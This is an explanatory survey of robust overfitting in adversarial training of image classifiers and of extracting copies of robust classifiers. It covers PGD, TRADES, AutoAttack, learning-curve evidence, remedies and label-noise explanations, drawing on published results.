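# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and in models extracted from robust classifiers

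## What adversarial training and model extraction are

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. It works within limits, but late in training the network often keeps improving against attacks on the images it trains on while getting worse against attacks on images it has never seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Model extraction is copying another party's classifier by sending it images and training a new network on its answers. If the original classifier is robust, the copy can show the same decline late in its own training.

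### Adversarial examples

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually let an attacker change each number by at most 8. This perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the full range. A person would normally see the same thing in the altered picture as in the original.

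A toy classifier shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose it rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A photograph of a cat scores +0.60. The attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number with a negative weight by the same amount (assume none is too close to 0 or 1 to move that far). Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 0.96, to −0.36, and the answer becomes "dog". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

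Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but anyone who has a network's parameters can compute its gradient. Like the weights in the toy case, the gradient gives the direction in which to push each number in the image.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower a loss L. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is large when the network is confidently wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

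$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, D the distribution that images and labels come from, and δ the attacker's change, whose largest entry may not exceed ε. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss were small for every permitted change to every image, no attack within the limit could succeed.

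Nobody can average over every possible image, so in practice researchers replace the expectation with a sum over the training images, as Rice and colleagues do. This substitution makes robust overfitting possible, because training can lower the sum while the expectation rises.

The training loop alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, then updates the parameters as if the altered images were ordinary training data. The network therefore never trains on exactly the same inputs twice, although the underlying photographs stay the same. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the maxima are exact. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the loss fell consistently in their experiments.

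The standard way to attack the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

If a colour value was 120 in the original image and the limit is 8, it may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size α = 2, from a random starting point inside the limit. If the value is 127 after a few steps and the gradient there is +0.004, raising the value slightly would raise the loss. The sign function discards the 0.004 and keeps the plus, so the step adds 2 and gives 129. This is outside the permitted range, so the projection, Π, returns it to the nearest permitted value, 128. If the gradient were −0.004 instead, the value would move to 125 and need no correction. The attacker updates all 3,072 values this way at once, then computes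 a new gradient at the new image.

The attacker can discard the size of the gradient because the limit applies to each value separately. A value that matters little can be changed as much as one that matters a lot, and changing one doesn't reduce how much the other can be changed.

Several small steps work better than one large one. The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every value by the full ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case a gradient-based attacker can find, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist.

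### TRADES

The main alternative objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's failures under attack into two kinds. Some images it gets wrong even without any alteration (natural error). Others it gets right, but they lie so near the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can carry them across (boundary error). The two add up exactly to the total error under attack. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term:

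$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image and x′ is the altered image. The difference from the min-max objective lies in what the correct label does. Mądry and colleagues attach the label to the altered image, and their attack pushes the prediction away from that label. In TRADES the label goes only with the unaltered image. The attack looks for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original, whether or not that prediction was right.

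The second term needs no label, so a trainer can compute it on unlabelled images. The trainer also has to choose 1/λ, which controls how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53 to 50.64 per cent and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.31 to 81.72 per cent.

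### Why robust accuracy needs a named attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

A robust accuracy figure means little without details of the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3 per cent. Under the same perturbation limit, its robust accuracy was 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8 per cent against PGD with 20 steps.

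PGD can badly overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The best step size differs from network to network. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

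Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

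Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4 per cent, but its accuracy was 89.48 per cent under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0 under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell much less for adversarially trained networks, from 47.04 to 44.04 per cent for a model from Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43 to 53.08 per cent for TRADES.

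Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defence models on the leaderboard. A PGD figure from one experiment should not be compared directly with an AutoAttack figure from another.

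### Model extraction

Someone who wants to copy a deployed classifier, the victim model, usually cannot see its parameters or its training images. They can send it inputs and read the outputs, often for a fee per request. That is enough for a procedure in four steps:

1. Collect images. The copier seldom has the victim model's own training data and uses surrogate data instead, such as photographs of the same kinds of object, unrelated photographs or synthetic pictures.
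2. Query the victim model with these images, either as they are or after altering them.
3. Record the answers. A hard label is the top class alone ("cat"). A soft label gives the scores or probabilities for all classes (cat 0.70, dog 0.25, the remaining 0.05 spread over the rest).
4. Train a new network, the extracted model, on the pairs of images and answers.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated extraction against two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, relying heavily on the confidence scores they returned. Withholding the scores made the attacks less effective but did not prevent them. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that every paper that compared probabilities with labels alone got better copies from probabilities. Probabilities, or soft labels, probably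 help because they include extra information, such as that a particular cat looks somewhat like a dog. But the review assessed copies on accuracy and agreement with the original, so the result may not hold for robustness.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how good a copy is. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the victim model. The two conflict whenever the victim model makes mistakes. If the victim model classifies 87 of 100 images correctly, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats all 13 errors, while a copy that corrects five of them gains accuracy but loses fidelity.

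Li, Xu and colleagues add a third aim, robustness, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*. The copy should withstand attacks about as well as the victim model does. They describe their study as the first to pursue this aim. Neither of the other aims guarantees robustness, because two networks can agree on every unaltered test image and still have class boundaries at very different distances from those images. That distance determines whether a change of 8/255 can move an image across a boundary. A copy that matched the victim model on every possible input would be equally robust, but Jagielski and colleagues argue that no method based on training on the victim model's outputs can be expected to achieve such a match.

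An extraction can use far more queries than source images, because a copier may alter the same images in a new way on every pass through them (an epoch) and query the victim model with each new version. With 5,000 source images and 200 epochs, that makes 5,000 × 200 = 1,000,000 queries. Li and colleagues define the query budget as the number of queries sent, and their algorithm adds 128 to the count for every batch of 128 altered images. But when they test the effect of the query budget, they vary the number of source images, from 1,000 to 5,000.

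The number of source images determines how much variety the copier has to work with. A million altered versions of 5,000 photographs are far less varied than a million separate photographs. The number of queries determines how much the copier pays and how much activity the victim model's owner could notice. Oliynyk and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attack to need millions of queries, as attacks using only artificial images usually do. By that standard, an attack with "only 5,000 images" may not be small if it queries the victim model with many altered versions of each image.

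### The best-to-final gap

Robust overfitting needs a measure that works for ordinary adversarial training and for extracted models alike. During training the experimenter saves the network at intervals and tests each saved version, or checkpoint, under a named attack. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust test accuracy, and the final checkpoint is the network at the end of training. The best-to-final gap is the difference:

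$$\text{gap} = \text{robust accuracy}_{\text{best}} - \text{robust accuracy}_{\text{final}}$$

Rice and colleagues publish error rates. Subtracting these from 100 gives their main CIFAR-10 run a best accuracy of 56.8 per cent and a final accuracy of 48.6, a gap of 8.2 points. They average the final figure over the last five epochs to smooth out chance variation, but the best figure is a single reading, the highest of many noisy ones. It is also selected on the same test images that supply the score, so it slightly overstates the network's accuracy, and a gap of a few tenths of a point may not reflect a real drop. The choice of attack can also affect which checkpoint counts as best. Li and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD and then report its accuracy under AutoAttack, although a different checkpoint might have scored higher under that attack.

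A gap also has to be read alongside the robust accuracy it starts from. A network that stays at 30 per cent throughout has a gap of zero but is still worse than one that falls from 57 to 49 per cent.

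## Learning curves that show the decline in robust accuracy

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy after each epoch of training. In ordinary training, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving or level off even after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models adversarially and found that training this long can greatly reduce robust accuracy.

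### The CIFAR-10 curve

For their main run, they used a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with ten times as many channels per layer as the basic design. They trained it for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

Robust test accuracy jumped to its peak of 56.8 per cent shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training. The final network withstood attacks on about 820 fewer of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than the best checkpoint did. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1 to 86.6 per cent over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline.

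Boundary error, the share of images that the network classified correctly before the attack altered them but not after, rose from 29.3 per cent at the best checkpoint (86.1 minus 56.8) to 38.0 per cent at the end. The network made slightly fewer mistakes on unaltered images, but the attack could change many more of its correct answers to wrong ones.

A curve like this shows when the decline began and how large it was, but not its cause, because several things change together after epoch 100. The updates become ten times smaller, the network fits its training images more closely, and the attacks in the training loop change along with the network they target. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed.

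### Other datasets and attacks

Rice and colleagues found a decline on all four datasets they tried. Besides CIFAR-10, these were SVHN, which has photographs of house-number digits; CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tried a second kind of perturbation limit. The limit used so far, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each colour value separately. The second, written ℓ2, caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 2.3 out of 255 each.

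All figures in this table are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points. Clean accuracy in the "best" column is measured at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Limit | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
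| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

The gap in percentage points can understate the relative loss when robust accuracy was low to begin with. The ℓ∞ gap is smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the network lost almost a quarter of its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10.

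Clean accuracy doesn't always rise while robust accuracy falls. It dropped by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 limit, and by 13.5 and 23.1 points on ImageNet, where these losses account for most of the large gaps in robust accuracy. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the share of ImageNet images that the network classified correctly but an attack could make it misclassify grew from 25.7 to 35.0 per cent. This rise of 9.3 points was similar to the 8.7-point rise on CIFAR-10.

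The ImageNet evidence is weaker than the rest. Rice and colleagues continued training published ResNet-50 models instead of starting from scratch, and they had no record of how the ℓ∞ model had been trained. Its robust accuracy first rose from 33.6 to 37.3 per cent, then declined. Its accuracy also varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five. The paper gives three different values for the ImageNet ℓ2 limit (76/255, 128/255 and 3), so that row shouldn't be compared with results from other papers. The decline is large enough that it is hard to attribute to noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

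The decline also occurs with other training methods. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, robust accuracy fell from 55.0 to 49.4 per cent with TRADES and from 46.3 to 40.2 per cent with training on one-step FGSM examples. Other researchers have since repeated the basic result. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports a large drop after the learning rate cut at epoch 100 for both an 18-layer ResNet and a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

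### What the learning rate cut does

Each update moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient of the loss. The trainer estimates the gradient for the whole training set from a batch of only 128 images, so the estimate is rough. At a learning rate of 0.1, the errors in these estimates move the parameters enough to keep them from settling. At 0.01, the parameters can settle into values that fit the training images more closely. At first this also improves accuracy on test images, which produces the jump. After a few epochs, the closer fit improves accuracy only on the training images.

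Since the trouble starts so soon after a sudden cut, a gentler reduction might seem likely to avoid it. Rice and colleagues compared the sudden cut with four alternatives on an 18-layer ResNet:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight-line fall from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to 0 over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule that climbs from 0 to 0.2 by epoch 80 and then falls back to 0

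The first three gave smoother curves with the same decline, and none of the four peaked as high as the sudden cut. The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, since its best checkpoint came near the end of training. But extending the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoints worse.

Robust accuracy still declines under smoother schedules because they also bring the learning rate down and keep it low. The SVHN runs support this reading. Rice and colleagues started them at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only at epoch 100, and robust accuracy began to fall before any cut in the rate, after the ninth epoch under the ℓ2 limit. So a sudden drop in the learning rate can't be necessary for robust overfitting. The curves don't show why low rates do harm, but later experiments on optimisation address that question.

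The size of the learning rate cut affects the best robust accuracy. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3 to 54.0 per cent, while cutting it only to 0.05 lowered the best to 50.7 per cent. In all these runs, robust accuracy declined after its peak.

A short enough schedule can end before the decline becomes visible. With cyclic learning rates and only 50 epochs, FGSM training finished at 46.8 per cent, about level with the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. This required choosing the length carefully, because the network hadn't learned enough with fewer epochs and began to overfit with more.

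### Wider networks do better and still decline

Rice and colleagues varied the width of the 28-layer Wide ResNet and found that larger networks had higher robust accuracy, even though they can fit their training data more closely. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8 to 58.2 per cent and the final one from 48.6 to 51.2. The gap between best and final accuracy narrowed slightly, from 8.2 to 7.0 points, but didn't close at any width.

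As width increased, final robust accuracy improved, got worse, and then improved again from a width factor of about 5. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error rate falls twice. In ordinary training, the second fall usually begins once a network is just large enough to fit its whole training set, but here it began well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images.

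Wider networks reached higher robust test accuracy, but at every width tested, training past the peak lowered it. These experiments show that longer training is not equivalent to greater width, although some researchers treat it as another way of making a model more complex. Double descent is a popular explanation for why huge networks don't overfit in ordinary training, and if the two were equivalent, longer adversarial training should eventually help as well.

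A plausible reason is that extra width helps a network represent a robust boundary but doesn't prevent overfitting as training continues. A robust classifier has to keep its boundaries outside a whole region around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, and a narrow network may be unable to represent one. But a wider network still trains on the same 50,000 photographs, and it can still learn details of them that don't carry over to others. At every width, the final checkpoint had higher robust accuracy on the training images than the best checkpoint did.

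### The decline grows with the perturbation limit, up to a point

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) plots learning curves for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 over 200 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. The decline grew with the limit and was much less pronounced at 2/255. This fits the smaller ℓ2 gaps on the three datasets of small images, since an ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change over a whole CIFAR image can move each value by only about 2.3/255.

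Beyond 8/255 the gap shrinks again:

| Limit in training | Epoch 10 | Best | Final | Gap | Share of best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that very large limits reduce robust overfitting, because the network learns less that it could later lose. The last column suggests a smaller effect, since robust accuracy starts lower at larger limits and the network loses about a tenth of it in every case. In proportion, the decline at 16/255 is nearly as bad as at 8/255.

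### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Training on FGSM examples can leave a network with no robustness to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found at large perturbation limits. The network often loses its robustness within a single epoch, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues saw robust accuracy drop to near zero when this happened. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), it began at epoch 9 of a run with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

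In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to a weak attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network withstands attacks on its training images, and the problem appears only when the same attack is run on unseen images. Running PGD on a batch of training images from time to time can therefore detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

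The same training method can suffer from both catastrophic and robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran FGSM training for 200 epochs with the recommended step of 10/255, it eventually overfitted catastrophically. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented that, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3 to 40.2 per cent. Using a stronger attack in training therefore solves only one of the two problems. Lin argues that both occur because the network memorises particular training patterns too thoroughly, but they still look quite different on a learning curve.

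### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from before the decline. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint that had the highest robust accuracy on them. With an 18-layer ResNet, this checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

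The 0.2-point difference also suggests that choosing the best checkpoint on the test images only slightly inflates the gap between the best and final checkpoints. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise chose its best checkpoints on held-out images, and standard methods still did significantly worse at the end of training.

Early stopping accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over ordinary PGD training. The published TRADES result, 56.6 per cent robust accuracy, had seemed a substantial improvement. But the public TRADES code trained for 76 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, so it stopped almost exactly at the peak. Rice and colleagues took the best checkpoint from ordinary PGD training, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, and measured 57.7 per cent. A comparison between methods is hard to interpret unless it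 reports both the best and the final checkpoint, or uses the same stopping rule for each method.

Early stopping avoids the decline in robust accuracy but does not remove its cause. It also misses any gains from further training, including half a point of clean accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 run. A better remedy would let training run to the end without losing robustness, and ideally would also raise peak robust accuracy.

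### Penalties, altered images and extra data

Rice and colleagues tried five standard remedies for overfitting on the same 18-layer ResNet and tuned the strength of those that had an adjustable setting. Two penalize large parameters by adding a term to the loss, either the sum of the parameters' absolute values (ℓ1) or the sum of their squares (ℓ2, or weight decay). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion. The last adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which fill half of every batch and are given labels guessed by an ordinary classifier (pseudo-labels).

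| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 |
| Pseudo-labelled data | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 |

(The paper's main table misprints the gap for the ℓ2 penalty as 55.2, which is the final error rate. Its appendix gives 8.8.)

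None of the five methods ended training with higher robust accuracy than the early-stopped network. Weak penalties did not prevent the decline, and strong ones did so only by restricting the network so much that it performed equally badly on training and test images. Cutout with larger squares slowed the decline but did not stop it, even at the best setting, a square 14 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. Mixup was better at preventing the decline, but its final clean accuracy was 76.7 per cent, against 81.8 for early stopping. The best checkpoints for the ℓ2 penalty, cutout and mixup were all within 0.4 points of the best one from plain adversarial training, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

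With pseudo-labelled data, by contrast, the smoothed curve was nearly flat, despite a gap of 6.9 points that would otherwise suggest severe robust overfitting. Robust accuracy swung across a range of almost 10 points from one epoch to the next, so the best checkpoint stood far above the average. That checkpoint reached 59.8 per cent, which was 6.5 points above the best result from plain adversarial training and far above any other remedy, but a trainer had to pick the right checkpoint to benefit. Later work with extra data improved on this considerably.

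### Vision transformers

Nearly all of these curves come from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. Many current systems instead use vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how each patch relates to all the others. There is less evidence on how the robust accuracy of vision transformers changes late in training.

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes vision transformers as particularly prone to overfitting in adversarial training and attributes this to their large parameter count and complex architecture. The parameter count is a doubtful explanation, because doubling the width of a convolutional network slightly narrowed the gap. Wei and colleagues compared the best and final checkpoints of DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. The final checkpoint relied less on features that several classes share, and the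 same change occurred in their convolutional networks as robust accuracy fell. This suggests a similar process in both kinds of network, but it is indirect evidence about the size of any decline.

Common training schedules for transformers may also be too short to reveal a decline in robust accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained three transformers pretrained on ImageNet for 40 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 35 and 38, so training ended five epochs after the first cut. In the convolutional run by Wei and colleagues at 8/255, the best checkpoint came eight epochs after the first cut, and the decline followed over the next 92. Ending training so soon after the first cut is a form of early stopping, whether or not robust accuracy would have fallen later. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision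 Transformers* (2022) advises that transformers don't need longer training to improve robustness, which would be sensible advice whether their robust accuracy levels off or falls.

A decline in robust accuracy may not be inevitable. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a very low robust test error. Their proof requires the useful signal to be strong enough relative to the noise, and the perturbation limit to be moderate relative to the signal. It also assumes that one patch of each image contains the signal and the others contain only random noise, which makes the data very different from real photographs.

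## Experiments that change the training labels

Several research groups have studied whether training labels cause robust overfitting. Adversarial training alters each image but keeps its original label, which may not suit the altered image. A network that fits such labels too closely late in training could lose accuracy on new images.

### A label that no longer fits

The usual training label is a hard label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a cat look a little like a dog, and that of all the images that look like the altered one, 70 per cent show cats and 30 per cent show dogs. The true probabilities are then 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, but the training label is still 1 for cat and 0 for dog.

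If the network gives "cat" a probability p, its cross-entropy loss on the hard label is −ln p, so training pushes p towards 1. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts this loss from 0.36 to 0.01. On new images of the same kind, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99.

Overconfidence alone wouldn't reduce accuracy, because a network predicts "cat" whether it gives that class a probability of 0.99 or 0.7. The harm more likely comes from the dogs among these images, which are labeled "dog" with equal certainty. The network can't fit both sets of labels using features the cats and dogs share, so it has to tell them apart by details peculiar to each photograph. Those details don't carry over to new images and can cause wrong predictions.

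### The formal argument

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They define label noise as the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true label, which is drawn at random according to the true probabilities. In the cat example, the label noise is 30 per cent. A small shift in the probabilities matters if it affects every image. An attack that moves 10 per cent of the probability away from the labelled class across the training set adds as much label noise as mislabelling a tenth of the images.

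Their argument has three steps. An attack that follows the gradient lowers the true probability of the labelled class. The trainer copies the old label anyway. The distance between the assigned and the true probabilities then sets a minimum for the label noise, p_e:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}}$$

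Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the labels before any attack. L is an upper limit on how fast the true probability changes as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability near the image. N is the number of training images, and the bound holds with probability 1 − γ. For 50,000 images and γ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.006.

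For small ε, the bound rises with the perturbation limit and falls as the data get better. But if every unaltered image has a completely certain label, q equals 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any noise. The smallest curvature is also probably close to zero for a photograph, since many of its 3,072 colour values hardly affect what it shows. The theorem gives conditions under which label noise must exist, but it does not show that CIFAR-10 contains much of it.

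A real attack follows the network's gradient rather than the gradient of the true probabilities. Dong, Liu and Shang address this by proving that a well-trained robust network approximates the true probabilities. The approximation is close only if many training images lie near one another relative to the perturbation limit, which is doubtful for photographs.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of altered images

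If unsuitable labels are enough to cause overfitting, it should occur even when the attack isn't adapted to the network being trained. Dong, Liu and Shang used a separate robust network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then kept the altered images fixed. They trained a new network on these images with standard training for 1,000 epochs. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the network overfitted markedly. Training on the unaltered images did not cause overfitting, and neither did training on images with Gaussian noise, even at a level of 80/255.

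Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that changes along with the network. The experiment is weaker evidence about the labels, because an attack adds patterns that networks associate with other classes, whereas Gaussian noise has no particular direction. The new network may have overfitted by learning those patterns, whether or not they changed what the picture most probably shows.

The same team then ran PGD training on 5,000 images while varying the perturbation limit. Overfitting grew with the limit, as the theorem suggests, and weakened when they kept only the images that an ensemble of robust networks classified most confidently. Those images are also easier to learn, so better labels may not fully explain the weaker overfitting.

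If label noise contributes to robust overfitting, robust accuracy should fall and then recover with enough training, as test accuracy can in ordinary training with many wrong labels. Dong, Liu and Shang saw this fall and recovery in a fairly wide network that they trained adversarially for around 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Rice and colleagues had seen no recovery in their much shorter main runs, and had taken this as a sign that longer training and greater width have different effects. The recovery has little practical use because it needs several times the usual amount of training, and it did not appear within 1,000 epochs under the usual stepped learning rate cuts.

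### Memorising random labels

Label noise can do harm only if a network can fit labels that the images don't support. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested the extreme case in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. These labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples.

A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached 99.6 per cent robust accuracy on the randomly labelled training images, about the same as with correct labels. Its clean accuracy on test images was 9.8 per cent, the level of guessing, and its robust accuracy was 0.15 per cent. PGD training failed to fit the random labels at any perturbation limit of 2/255 or more.

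PGD training failed because of the optimisation, since the network clearly had the capacity to fit the random labels. TRADES includes a loss on unaltered images, and the network memorised those first. PGD training uses attacked images from the start, and its gradients changed too abruptly between updates for the network to make progress. When Dong, Xu and colleagues began with unaltered images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

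These experiments show that a network can memorise unsuitable labels, but not that it does so with the real labels. For real labels, the paper observes that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation limits, where the original label should still fit, and that different networks tended to have high losses on the same training images. The rank correlation between the losses of two networks was 0.85 with the same architecture and 0.78 with different ones. This means that, for two training images picked at random, the same image had the higher loss in both networks about 92 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. Many of the images with the highest losses are difficult to recognise, and some may be mislabelled.

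Wrong labels in the dataset itself are known to damage robustness. In experiments from *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), accuracy under PGD fell sharply as networks fitted a larger number of randomly assigned labels, while clean accuracy fell far more slowly. The CIFAR-10 learning curve has a similar pattern.

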